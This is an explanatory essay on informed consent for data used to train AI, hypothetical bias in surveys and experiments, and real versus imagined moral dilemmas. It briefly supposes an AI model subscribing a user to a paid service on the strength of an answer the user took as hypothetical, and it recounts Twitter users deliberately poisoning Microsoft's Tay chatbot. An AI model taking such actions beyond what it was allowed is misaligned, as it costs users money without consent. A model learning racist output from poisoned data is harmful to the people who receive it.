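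Players therefore knew that they were filming a place and sending the film to Niantic. The terms of service, quoted in PocketGamer.biz's *Niantic says Pokémon Go data isn't training military drones*, also gave the company a perpetual, transferable license to use, copy, modify, market and distribute the recordings. Niantic promoted the technology it was building, so a curious player could have found out that the scans were used to build a map for machines, but few players are likely to have looked.

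The map lets a device find its location by comparing its camera images with earlier recordings of the same place. This method, called visual positioning, can work where satellite navigation fails. Niantic also used the scans to train AI models that recognize and interpret physical spaces. In 2025 it sold Pokémon Go and some of its other games to Scopely, a Saudi-owned company, for $3.5 billion, and a new company, Niantic Spatial, took over the mapping business. That December, Niantic Spatial announced a partnership with Vantor, an American company that makes positioning software for drones, including military ones.

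The Dutch newspaper Trouw connected the game to the partnership in June 2026, and other outlets followed. The *Guardian*'s report, *Pokémon Go data trained AI that could assist military drones* (Taylor, 2026), includes statements from both companies. The Decoder's *Pokémon Go data helped train AI now linked to military drones* adds details about the technology and Vantor's other contracts. The reports support some claims much better than others.

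| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Players' scans helped train Niantic's AI models | Documented | Niantic Spatial confirms it |
| Niantic Spatial and Vantor are combining their technology so that drones and vehicles can navigate without GPS | Documented | The companies' own announcement |
| Vantor received the players' scans | Denied, with no published evidence for it | Both companies' statements to Taylor |
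| Vantor's products benefit from what the models learned from the scans | A reasonable inference | Pokémon GO Hub argues that a partner would use the technology it has access to, but nobody has published how much the scans contribute |
| Military drones already navigate with this technology | Not established | Both companies describe the partnership as being at an early stage |
| The scans are part of Vantor's US Army contract, worth up to $217 million | Not established | The Decoder notes that there is no public evidence of this |

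Niantic Spatial told the gaming site IGN that sharing Pokémon Go data is not part of its agreement with Vantor. PocketGamer.biz reports this as a denial that the data is training military drones. The denial is compatible with Taylor's headline, because the scans trained Niantic's models, Niantic Spatial is working with Vantor, and Vantor's customers include armed forces. The scans could therefore help a military drone find its way even if Vantor never receives them. A player who worries about a defense contractor holding a video of their street has good reason to care whether Vantor gets the scans, but one who objects to helping any army navigate may not.

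The reporting contains no evidence that in 2021, more than four years before the partnership, Niantic was planning to work with a defense company, so it doesn't show that Niantic concealed such a plan. Still, a company that builds navigation for places without GPS could have guessed that armies would be interested, because they jam each other's satellite signals. Vantor's chief product officer, Peter Wilczynski, was open about the military market in December 2025, when he discussed the partnership in terms of "the modern battle space".

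Niantic Spatial knew about the partnership by then. Based on an interview with Michael Steranka, who works on the game, Pokémon GO Hub believes that scans continued to go to Niantic's mapping business after the sale. If that is still true, the people who ask for scans today know something that Niantic perhaps did not know in 2021, and they could add a sentence about it to the scanning screen.

### Labeling images for the Pentagon

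The Intercept reported in 2019 that crowd workers had unknowingly helped build an AI system for American military drones. Google was developing the system under Project Maven, a Defense Department program to help Air Force analysts sort through thousands of hours of drone video and choose targets. In October 2017, Google sent satellite images and labeling instructions to CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight, whose platform splits large jobs into small tasks for people around the world. The workers labeled parts of the images so that Google's program could learn to tell buildings, trees and other objects apart. The Pentagon wanted its officials to be able to select any building in the images and see which people and vehicles were connected to it.

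Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed that the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military. Figure Eight let its clients decide whether to identify themselves, and most chose not to. One former worker recalled that tasks usually came with a reason, such as that drawing boxes around a product would help machines recognize it, but not with the name of the company that would receive the data. A reason like that would have been true of Maven too, but it would have given only the immediate purpose of the labels and left out the military one, which some workers would have cared about most.

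Google can't claim it was unsure how the labels would be used, since it knew the client and the purpose when it sent the images. Secrecy is a more serious excuse, because a defense ministry may not want to reveal which images it is studying. But Google and Figure Eight could have told workers that the labels were for military use without naming the program or describing its goals. Some workers would then have turned the job down, and a few might have accepted it to spoil the labels. Having several workers label each image would catch many of the spoiled labels. The refusals would have been a drawback for Google, but a main reason to tell workers is to let them refuse.

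It's hard to know how many workers would have refused. When Google's own employees learned about the project, several resigned and others protested openly, and Google did not renew the contract. Their reaction is good evidence that the client's identity mattered, but we can't infer much from it about people who were choosing between this task and no pay. Pleskow said in 2018 that he had heard of no discontent among Figure Eight's workers after the news came out, but workers who had never learned the client's name might not have realized the news was about them. Figure Eight also had many users in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia. The Intercept did not report where the Maven workers lived, but a Russian working for the Pentagon could have wanted to know for reasons of personal safety as well as conscience.

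Workers who label data for AI companies still often seem to have to guess what their work is for. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a union of Google workers and an advocacy group, is based on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. It found that big technology companies employ these workers through a complex network of contractors, and that non-disclosure agreements make it risky for them to speak out. In the survey, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, 36% believed they were training it to replace their own, and more than half were concerned about AI's role in surveillance. Because the survey recorded beliefs and worries, it can't show what the clients did with the work. Some workers do know whose product they are working on, including one interviewee who rates search results for Google. But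 workers can know that the client is Google without knowing the purpose, since Google builds both search engines and, in Maven's case, software for drones.

### Do people give different answers when they know an AI will learn from them?

Someone who knows what an answer is for may change it to get a better result, like the residents who exaggerate how often they would use a bus stop. If people do this whenever they are training an AI, developers who disclose the stakes will get worse data. The psychologist Wouter Kool and his colleagues Lauren Treiman and Chien-Ju Ho have tested part of this idea with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Accepting any offer above zero earns the second player more money than rejecting it, but people often reject offers that seem unfair.

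In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) analyzed how 213 people responded to 24 offers each of between $1 and $6, half supposedly from an AI and half from another person. The experimenters told 110 of them that their choices would train an AI that they would play against in a later session, and showed them a small webcam icon and a reminder on the screen in every round. The other 103 were told nothing about training. Those who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3). Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 1% of the time. For offers of $4 or more, the groups did not differ detectably.

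This could easily have been strategic, since an AI that learned that people reject low offers might make them better ones in the later session. So in a second experiment, Treiman and colleagues told 127 people that they would face the AI themselves and 107 that only other people would. A control group of 101 was again told nothing. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, and they did not differ significantly from each other. People were apparently as willing to give up money to benefit strangers as to benefit themselves.

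Participants may not have been thinking about strangers, either. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, reports similar results when participants believed that nobody in the study would ever meet the AI. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) describes five experiments, each with 200 to 300 people. In one, the researchers removed the webcam icon in case it made people feel watched, and the effect remained, according to Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*. When participants returned two or three days later, they kept rejecting unfair offers even though the experimenters had told them the training was over. Kool suggests, in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, that people may not have considered the future at all. The mention of training could have brought out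 a dislike of unfairness they already had.

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) tested this more directly. Participants trained an AI that would respond to proposals, including in some cases their own. Someone trying only to maximize their earnings would accept every low offer, because that earns money immediately and teaches the AI to accept low offers later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. This is evidence against the idea that they were changing their answers for profit, though the profit was tiny. In the 2023 experiments, a participant received 5% of the earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost at most 15 cents.

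Disclosure changed the data, but whether it made the data worse depends on the developer's goal. If the developer wants an AI that makes offers people consider fair, the choices of people who know they are training it may be a better guide. If the developer wants to predict how people behave when no AI is learning from them, those choices will be misleading. Treiman gives the example of a self-driving car in St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights. If people drive unusually carefully because they know the car is learning from them, it may learn to stop when drivers behind it expect it to go.

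Knowing that an AI will affect other people doesn't always change what people do. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, ran an experiment with students in Frankfurt. In each pair, one student repeatedly chose between two ways of dividing money with the other, and an algorithm learned from these choices and then made one more division. When only the current pair was affected, students chose the selfish option 70.3% of the time. Students in another group, who knew their choices would also help train an algorithm that decided for a future pair, chose the selfish option 71.1% of the time. The difference was only 0.8 points, but each group had just 34 decision-makers, so an effect of up to about eight points in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

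Students chose selfishly less often when they might suffer from it themselves. Klockmann and colleagues gave two further groups a share of what the algorithm would pay the future pair. In one group, each student knew which person's payment they would share in, and they chose selfishly 73.0% of the time. In the other, each student had a 50% chance of sharing in the payment of the person they had shortchanged, and the figure fell to 58.7%. Self-interest can explain some of this drop but not all of it, according to the researchers' calculations. A notice that mentions only the effects on strangers may therefore influence decisions less than its author hopes.

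Better evidence of strategic answers comes from a field experiment that Björkegren and colleagues ran in Kenya. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) describes how they built an app that imitated a digital lender and rewarded people if it guessed that they had a high income. People who could see exactly how the app weighed each piece of information tended to change their data in the direction that helped them, though by very different amounts. People with only vague information about the rule often failed to do even that. This suggests that disclosure invites manipulation mainly when people gain from a particular answer and know how to produce it. A developer can usually explain what an answer is for and whom it will affect without publishing the scoring formula.

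Some people will corrupt an AI's training data without being paid. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and users deliberately taught it to produce racist and antisemitic messages. The company shut it down within 16 hours. Ratings of ChatGPT are open to similar campaigns, so developers need to look for coordinated ratings whether or not they tell users how the ratings are used. People have less to gain from lying about a Pokémon Go scan or an image label. A player can't easily change the statue being scanned, and other workers can check whether a box surrounds a building.

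In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), the most recent study in the series, participants could agree to AI training and, if they wanted, read how their data would train an AI for future players. Most agreed without reading. They played much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the explanation rejected more unfair offers. The readers had chosen to read, so they may have been more concerned about fairness to begin with. But if the pattern holds, a disclosure that few people read will barely affect the data. In a second experiment, brief and detailed explanations led to similar reading times and similar changes in behavior, so a short disclosure next to a thumbs-up button may work as well as a longer one.

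### When nobody yet knows the later use

A company cannot disclose a use it hasn't thought of. Lawyers often solve this by asking for permission to do almost anything, as in the license for Pokémon Go recordings. Such a license covers work with a defense company, but a player who read it wouldn't learn that such work is a realistic possibility. Players are also unlikely to have seen it. Newman and Sawicki (2026) write in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* that very few users read the terms of AI services and that even fewer understand their legal implications.

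One alternative is to name the categories of use that might matter to people. In 2021, Niantic could have put this above the scan button: "Your scan will help build a map that machines use to find their position. We may license it to other companies, and we have not ruled out military customers." That would have been accurate even if Niantic had no military customer in mind. "Your scan may guide missiles" would have been an overstatement given what was known then, and might have scared players away from a mostly harmless activity. A category is useful if it separates people who would agree from people who would refuse. "Product improvement" is too broad to do this, because it could cover better maps for both the game and a drone.

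A company could also promise limits, such as never licensing its map for military use. This would give players a firmer assurance than a list of possible uses, and the company wouldn't have to predict every use. If Niantic had promised in 2021 only that it would never give players' scans to a defense contractor, it would have kept that promise by its successor's account, but players who relied on it might still have felt cheated. A useful promise would have to cover both the scans and the models trained on them, and bind any later owner of the data. Since 2025, one company has run the game and another has owned the mapping technology, which few players can have expected when they filmed a statue for an in-game reward.

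A company can also ask again when a new use comes up. People who take part in scientific research have a similar option. Data & Society's *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* points out that they can nearly always withdraw their consent. Asking again is harder in a phone game, because many players will have left or changed their email address, and the company would have to decide whether silence means no. If it has removed names from the scans to protect people's privacy, it may no longer know whom to ask or whose scans to delete. Once a model has learned from millions of recordings, the company might have to retrain it to remove one player's contribution, so it should ask before it trains a model for the new purpose.

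Frequent requests would also cause the same approval fatigue that users of coding agents experience. People don't need a message each time Niantic Spatial improves a street map. Asking again makes sense when the new use is material and falls outside what people could reasonably have expected, as a move from a children's game to defense work surely does. For Maven's workers, a request at the start would have been enough, because Google already knew the purpose.

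Developers also have a practical reason to ask. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*, studied contributors to the photo site Unsplash whose pictures became training data for commercial AI. They note that creators can respond to such uses by restricting access to their existing work, making different things or making nothing new. A company that surprises its contributors may therefore get less data from them in future, even if it keeps what it already has.

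## Surveys that ask what people would pay

Pokémon Go players and Figure Eight's workers did not know how their contributions would be used. Survey respondents often assume that their answers will have no effect, even though governments base decisions on some of them. Contingent valuation is a survey method that asks people what they would pay for something no market sells, such as a clean aquifer or the survival of a rare bird. The survey describes a project and a way of paying for it, such as a tax, then asks either for the most a person would pay or whether they would pay a stated price. Agencies use the results to weigh the costs and benefits of policies, and courts accept them as evidence of environmental damage, such as that from an oil spill.

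Survey respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state, and they tend to state more than people actually pay. Experimenters have measured this hypothetical bias using goods they can really sell, including hunting permits, strawberries and electric juicers. One group says what it would pay, another group actually pays, and the experimenters divide the first group's average by the second's.

Suppose cleaning a lake would cost each household $24. In a survey, households say they would pay $27 on average, but similar households that have to hand over the money pay $20, so the stated amount is 1.35 times the actual one. An official who relied on the survey would approve the project, expecting a net benefit of $3 per household, or $30,000 in a town of 10,000 households. Based on actual payments, the project would lose $4 per household, or $40,000 in total. Correcting too much can also lead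 to a bad decision. An official who assumed that people always exaggerate threefold would cut the $27 to $9 and reject a project costing $15 per household, even though households would pay $20 for it.

### Why estimates of the bias disagree

In 2001, the economists John List and Craig Gallet estimated that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of about three. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, collected 83 comparisons from 28 studies and found that the median ratio of stated to actual payment was only 1.35.

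Much of the disagreement comes from comparing a mean with a median. The mean of the 83 ratios was 2.60, which Murphy and colleagues describe as consistent with List and Gallet's data. The ten largest ratios, which average 10.3, raise the mean well above the 1.54 average of the other 73. Most experiments find moderate exaggeration, but a few find far more. Murphy and colleagues looked for a pattern in the extreme cases and found none, so an official with a single survey can't tell whether its exaggeration is moderate or extreme.

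The two reviews also counted different studies. List and Gallet included questions about how much compensation people would demand to give something up. Two of the comparisons based on those questions came from one experiment, and their ratios were at least 17 times the mean of the others. That experiment also used an open question for the hypothetical group and an auction for the group that paid, so the difference in format could explain part of the gap. Murphy and colleagues left out compensation questions and required the same format for both groups.

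Later reviews use more data but haven't established a single figure for the overstatement. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, from the Montreal research center CIRANO, covers 462 observations from 87 studies and estimates that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two. It argues against arbitrarily removing extreme results. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) analyzes 131 studies and finds that the size of the bias depends on the format of the question and the precautions researchers take. An agency probably can't correct its survey results by dividing them all by the same factor.

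People may exaggerate what they would pay by a larger factor when more money is involved. In Murphy and colleagues' simplest model, people who say $10 would pay about $10, while people who say $32.50 would pay about half that. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because when someone who would pay $15 says $45, the exaggeration raises both the stated amount and its ratio to the real one. Experiments in which the researchers set the stakes themselves provide better evidence.

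### Caution that appears only with real money

Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave people ten choices between a safe lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. Each lottery's chance of paying its higher amount was 10% in the first choice and rose by ten percentage points with every choice until it reached 100%. Someone who cared only about average winnings would take the safe lottery four times and then switch, so more safe choices indicate more caution.

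With these small payoffs, people made 5.2 safe choices on average. Holt and Laury then multiplied every payoff by 20, 50 or 90.

| Payoffs multiplied by | Safe choices, hypothetical money | Safe choices, real money |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

At the highest stakes, the risky lottery paid either $346.50 or $9. Six of the 18 people who played for real money refused to take any chance of ending up with the $9. When the money was imaginary, the same people were about as cautious as they had been with a couple of real dollars at stake.

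Only 37 people took part at the two highest levels. The economist Glenn Harrison and his colleagues pointed out that everyone who played for high real stakes had already made the choices at low stakes, and most had also made them with high hypothetical payoffs, so practice could have changed their answers. Holt and Laury accepted the criticism and in 2004 ran a new experiment in which each of 168 students saw only one version. Raising the payoffs twentyfold increased the average number of safe choices from 5.7 to 6.7 with real money, and from 5.6 to 5.7 with hypothetical money.

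At low stakes, then, it made almost no difference whether the money was real. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* reports a similar pattern for generosity. In a dictator game, one person decides how to divide a sum with a stranger. Participants were more selfish with a real £5 than with an imaginary £5, but no more selfish with a real £1 than with an imaginary £1. If this holds generally, hypothetical questions are least reliable when a lot depends on the decision, which is also when real tests cost the most.

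Some participants make the opposite mistake. In a separate study of 299 people, many who read the standard instructions for a hypothetical game still expected real money. Only an explicit statement that "unfortunately, the money is not real" cleared up the confusion. Researchers who use the standard instructions may therefore underestimate hypothetical bias, because some people in their hypothetical group think they are playing for real money.

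### When a study finds no difference

Several recent experiments found no statistically significant difference between answers given under real and hypothetical stakes, and some researchers cite them as a reason to stop paying participants. The economist Jack Fitzgerald, in *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects* (2024), argues that this doesn't follow, for two reasons.

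The simpler reason is that a small or noisy experiment can miss a large difference. To show that a difference is negligible, researchers have to rule out one big enough to matter. Fitzgerald credits Pablo Brañas-Garza and colleagues with doing this for the average number of safe choices in their version of Holt and Laury's test.

His main argument is that most experiments measure the effect of changing something, and the average gap between real and hypothetical answers doesn't show whether that effect is right. The version published in 2026 uses the example of a sustainability label on food. With invented prices, the problem looks like this:

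| | Hypothetical | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Without the label | $5 | $4 |
| With the label | $5 | $6 |
| Effect of the label | $0 | +$2 |

The hypothetical experiment doesn't show any of the label's effect. A researcher who compared only the averages would find no hypothetical bias, because both columns average $5. To detect the bias, the researcher has to vary both the label and the stakes, and compare the label's effect under real and hypothetical stakes.

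Fitzgerald found three experiments with suitable data. In one, people divided five euros with a stranger, and the money started out either in their own envelope or in the stranger's. Making the stakes hypothetical raised giving by about 9 percentage points but lowered the estimated effect of starting with the money in one's own envelope by about 9.5 points. The second estimate is too imprecise to prove much by itself. In another experiment, hypothetical stakes made people 18 points more likely to say they would buy yogurt, but did not clearly change the effect of shopping in virtual reality.

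Fitzgerald's most striking example is a study of vaccination by Campos-Mercade and colleagues. People who said they would get vaccinated were much more likely to do so. But an incentive based on donations increased the number who got vaccinated while reducing the number who said they would. A health agency that tested the incentive only in a survey would have rejected it even though it worked. Such reversals may be unusual. *Hypothetical nudges provide directional but noisy estimates of real behavior change* (2025) compared five field studies with imagined versions of the same situations, and found the imagined versions useful for predicting the direction of an effect but unreliable for predicting its size.

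The disclosure effect compares answers to two wordings, so it is an effect in Fitzgerald's sense. If nobody in the experiment has anything to lose, even a precise estimate may be wrong for people who do. For example, the volunteers who tested the Cumulative Consent Ledger judged invented cases. In a company whose invoices were really at risk, the ledger's benefit could be smaller because people would read the ordinary prompt more carefully, or larger because they would make more use of the extra facts.

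### Warning people that they exaggerate

One remedy is to tell people about hypothetical bias before they answer. Economists call this cheap talk, because the words don't change anyone's payoff. Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor made the method well known in 1999. Cummings and Osborne's *Valuing Environmental Damages with Stated Preference Methods* (1996), an earlier report to the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes the experiments in detail.

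Participants first earned money in an unrelated trading game. They then voted on whether everyone in the room should give $10 to a cause. If more than half voted yes, everyone paid. In the hypothetical version, the experimenter asked them to suppose they were holding such a vote. In the cheap talk version, the experimenter also read out a script of about two pages. It described how people had voted on the same cause with real and with imaginary money and discussed why the results differed. As part of the script, the experimenter asked participants to vote as if they would really have to pay.

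| What the money would fund | Yes, hypothetical | Yes, hypothetical with warning | Yes, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation land in Georgia | 42.6% | 27.0% | 25.3% |
| A guide to water testing in Albuquerque | 46.4% | 34.5% | 29.7% |
| Rainforest in Costa Rica | 68.3% | 48.5% | 48.9% |
| A walking and cycling trail in Atlanta | 21.6% | Not tested | 24.5% |

Cummings and Osborne tried the warning on three causes, and each time it brought the vote close to the real one. They conclude that it appears to eliminate the bias. The share who said yes fell for all three causes, so the drop is unlikely to be chance, but the evidence that the warning closed the whole gap is weaker, for the reason Fitzgerald gives. Only 84 people heard the warning before the Albuquerque vote. With groups of that size, the share who said yes after the warning could plausibly be anywhere from 7 points below the real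 share to 17 points above it, which was the size of the original gap.

It's also unclear why the warning works. It may help people imagine paying, or they may just infer from it which way the experimenter expects their votes to move. A version of the warning without the earlier results produced almost the same vote in Albuquerque, 33.9%, so participants were probably not copying the numbers. But they still heard that people say yes too often. The Atlanta trail would have been a good test, because hypothetical votes for it were already about right. If the warning had pushed support well below 24.5%, it would have created a bias. Cummings and Osborne did not try the warning there because they had no bias to remove.

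Experience with a real vote may work as well as explanation. In another version, participants voted hypothetically on one cause, voted on it again for real money, and then voted hypothetically on a different cause. In this last vote, 28.2% supported the Georgia land and 22.4% the Albuquerque guide. Support for the land was close to its level in the real vote on that cause. Support for the guide was 7 points lower than in its real vote, though that difference could be due to chance.

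Other researchers have had mixed success with cheap talk. In some studies it changed only the answers of people who faced higher payments, or of those who didn't know the product well. The larger reviews are more favorable on average. Penn and Hu found that cheap talk reduces the bias. The CIRANO review found the same, but also that remedies of this kind work better for private goods. This is a problem for contingent valuation, which is mainly used to value public goods.

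### Making the answer count

Another remedy is to give people a reason to answer truthfully. In *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, Carson and Groves (2007) apply standard economic theory to surveys. They argue that the most important factor is consequentiality, the respondent's belief that the answer could influence something they care about. A respondent who believes this has a reason to choose the answer that gets them the best outcome. If they are sure that nothing depends on the answer, every answer has the same result and the theory can't predict which one they will give.

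That answer isn't always the truth. Suppose an agency asks for the most a household would pay to clean the lake. If the household expects a bill for whatever amount it names, it should name a low one and let others pay. If it expects the same fixed tax whatever it says, and wants the lake cleaned, it should name a huge one. A yes-or-no vote can remove both temptations. Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, take four conditions from Carson and Groves's work and prove that together they are enough to make a truthful vote the best one:

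- Voters care about the outcome.
- The authority can make everyone pay if the project goes ahead.
- The vote is a yes or no on a single project.
- More yes votes never make the project less likely, and sometimes make it more likely.

The proof compares what a voter can expect from each answer. In terms of money, it comes to this:

gain from voting yes instead of no = increase in the chance that the project passes × (its value to the voter − its cost to the voter)

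Suppose a voter values the clean lake at $30 and would have to pay $24. If one more yes raises the chance of passing by one in a thousand, voting yes is worth 0.001 × $6, or 0.6 cents. For someone who values the lake at $20, it is worth minus 0.4 cents. A yes never lowers the chance of passing, so whether it helps or hurts the voter depends only on whether the lake is worth its price to them. Exaggerating can't help, because a yes counts the same whether the voter values the lake at $25 or $2,500.

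If a condition fails, people may not answer honestly. When they can vote yes and later refuse to pay, voting yes costs them nothing. When they expect the agency to offer a $15 plan if the $24 plan fails, someone who values the lake at $30 may vote no and wait for the cheaper plan. Surveys that ask about several projects in a row have a similar weakness, because a respondent may think supporting one project reduces the chance of another.

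Vossler and colleagues tested the theory in Quebec, where residents made choices about planting rows of trees on farmland. Three groups made choices that could cost them real money, and one of these groups didn't know how the votes would be turned into a decision. The three groups did not differ detectably in how much they were willing to pay. A fourth group paid nothing and heard only that policymakers would see the results. This group's answers differed from the paying groups' answers, but the difference was not statistically significant when the researchers counted only people who thought they had more than a "weak" chance of influencing policy.

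This supports the remedy, with two reservations. First, people who believe that officials listen to surveys may differ in other ways from those who don't, so the belief may not be why their answers were more realistic. Second, any chance above zero is enough in the formula, yet people who saw only a weak chance did not answer like those who paid. A stake of 0.6 cents may be too small to outweigh the pleasure of voting for trees.

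The theory also raises doubts about the estimates of hypothetical bias. In *Consequentiality*, Carson, Groves and List (2014) ran a field experiment with votes on a public good and found results consistent with the theory. They question whether experiments in which answers plainly had no consequences are relevant to real contingent valuation surveys, whose respondents may think the government will act on their answers.

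An agency can use this remedy honestly only if the answers really may affect its decision. If the minister has already decided, telling people that their votes will shape policy overstates the stakes, even if it improves the data. An AI assistant could easily understate them. If it asks "Would you pay $15 a month for backups?" and treats a yes as permission to subscribe, the user thinks the question is hypothetical when it isn't. Asking "Shall I subscribe you to backups for $15 a month?" avoids the problem.

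### Which answer is the real preference?

Hypothetical bias is a bias only if real payments show what people truly want. Murphy and colleagues state this assumption about real payments, and most of the literature shares it. The usual defense is that people who have to pay must consider what else they could do with the money and live with the result, whereas a survey lets them feel generous without spending anything.

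But real payments can understate how much people value something. If a charity asks for donations to clean the lake, a household that values the cleanup at $30 may free ride, giving nothing and hoping that the neighbors pay. Participants in Cummings and Osborne's real votes could have done something similar by voting no and leaving the cause to other donors. Cummings and Osborne ran a version meant to rule this out, and preliminary results from 109 people still showed a gap of 16 points. Free riding therefore probably doesn't explain most of the difference in those experiments, though it may in others.

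People can also be inconsistent when the stakes are real. Someone might prefer a certain $100 to an 80% chance of $150, but prefer a 20% chance of $150 to a 25% chance of $100. The second pair just divides both probabilities in the first by four. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, that shouldn't change the preference. Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024) found in *How Real is Hypothetical?* that people departed from the theory more often as the stakes rose. Some philosophers would defend such choices as reasonable. But if someone treats choices with real money as a person's true preferences because those choices are more rational, they have to explain this result.

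AI assistants can learn what a user wants from the user's words or choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two in an experiment with 267 Americans, held in three sessions between February and April 2026. Participants made 13 choices between lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received the choices and another received the instructions. Each predicted what the participant would pick in 13 new pairs.

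The copy that saw the choices was right 74% of the time, the copy that read the instructions 71%, and a copy with no information about the participant 65%. Two past choices were as useful as the written instructions, if they were not too easy. The difficulty seems to be putting preferences into words, since predictions were right 73% of the time when Claude wrote the instructions itself, based on a participant's choices.

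The advantage of choices was small. The AI did better with choices for 46% of participants, better with instructions for 28%, and equally well with both for the rest. Participants were also poor judges of which method suited them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the better one, which is not clearly more than chance.

The experiment tested how well people communicate what they want, and it did not hide the stakes from them. Participants knew that any of their choices might determine a cash bonus and that the AI would use their instructions to choose for them, so the gap between 74% and 71% isn't hypothetical bias. Holt and Laury's results suggest that an assistant that learned from imaginary choices might take risks with hundreds of real dollars that its user would refuse.

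Ellis and Huang also gave AI models both a participant's past choices and their instructions in cases where the two led to different predictions. Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Neither the instructions nor the choices are always the right ones to follow. A user who has made risky investments for years and now writes "avoid losses" may be describing themselves badly, or may have decided to change. The assistant can't tell which from the past choices, but the user can clarify if the assistant asks before it invests and states how much they could lose.

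The best guide to a decision about a particular action is usually what the person chooses when they know its consequences and expect them to happen. Real choices are therefore better evidence than survey answers, though not better than every written instruction, and choices people made without knowing what depended on them should count for little. Surveys may still be useful for deciding what a community should do. A resident who would not donate $24 to the lake may sincerely want a tax that makes everyone pay that amount, and could choose that tax in a binding vote.

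## Moral dilemmas answered as hypotheticals and used to build rules

Researchers have asked people to choose who gets hurt in moral dilemmas, and have turned the answers into rules for driverless cars, kidney transplants and food donations. The best-known dilemma is the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot proposed in 1967. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can pull a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one. Psychologists can't stage this for real, so for decades they mostly asked people to imagine it.

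### Five mice or one

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested a version of the trolley problem with mice at Ghent University. One at a time, 192 students entered a laboratory with an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter told each student that the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said whether they would press the button.

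Of the students with live mice in front of them, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of those who only imagined the situation said they would. Given the size of the groups, the true gap could plausibly be from about 7 to 29 points. Bostyn and colleagues don't describe assigning students to the two versions at random, and those in the laboratory also faced a countdown and had an experimenter standing behind them. The gap therefore reflects more than the belief that the shock was real.

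Students said afterwards that they had been 55% sure, on average, that the mice would not be shocked. Only 12 had been certain of it, and leaving them out didn't change the results. Most students felt very uncomfortable, so they were probably not treating the decision as a game, but many must have been acting on a suspicion that the mice were safe.

Bostyn and colleagues also reported that answers to ordinary dilemmas did not predict what students did with live mice. All the students had rated, on a five-point scale, how appropriate it was to sacrifice one to save several in ten trolley-style dilemmas. Each extra point multiplied the odds of saying they would press the button by 2.14 among students who imagined the mice. For students who faced live mice, each point multiplied the odds of pressing it by 1.35, which could easily be chance.

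Critics replied in the same journal. Evans and Brandt (2019) tested whether the two links differed and found no statistically significant difference. Plunkett and Greene (2019) combined each student's ratings of sacrificing and of refusing to sacrifice into one score, and found the data inconclusive on whether that score was linked to real behavior.

In their reply, Bostyn and Roets accepted that the study was far too small to compare the two links, and they rejected the combined score on statistical grounds. They still held that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for behavior, which seems too strong. Based on their published figures, the plausible range for the laboratory group's 1.35 is roughly 0.7 to 2.7, which includes the 2.14 found among students who only imagined the mice. The laboratory group had also rated the dilemmas a week or two earlier, while the other students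 rated them just before imagining the mice, and the delay alone could have weakened the link.

### When people could be harmed

Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, pointed out that they had already run a real version with people and found the opposite. Their participants could click a switch so that one child in a Ugandan orphanage, rather than five, lost a meal.

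| Who would be harmed | Who decided | Would divert the harm (imagined) | Diverted the harm (real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | Students in Ghent | 66% | 84% |
| Children in Uganda | British participants | 91% | 80% |
| Children in Uganda | Chinese participants | 73% | 49% |

Bostyn and Roets replied that the meals were extras provided because of the experiment, and that the children would get them weeks later on another continent, so nobody had to watch a victim suffer. That may well explain the reversal, but it also means a developer can't correct a set of hypothetical answers by adding 18 points, because the error may run in either direction.

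The gap can be much larger when the person deciding has something to gain. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people £20 each, which they could spend to reduce a series of electric shocks to a stranger. Any money they kept might be multiplied by up to ten. They kept £12.52 on average, while 26 people who imagined the situation said they would keep an average of £1.53. In a separate survey, 74% of respondents predicted that people would be kinder when the shocks were real.

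Part of that gap probably came from the wording. The imagined version was a short text with one question about the whole £20, whereas the real one had 20 separate decisions, each with a video of the stranger's hand. When FeldmanHall and colleagues added more of this context to the imagined version, answers moved gradually closer to what people really did. A fuller description of the stakes can therefore make hypothetical answers more realistic.

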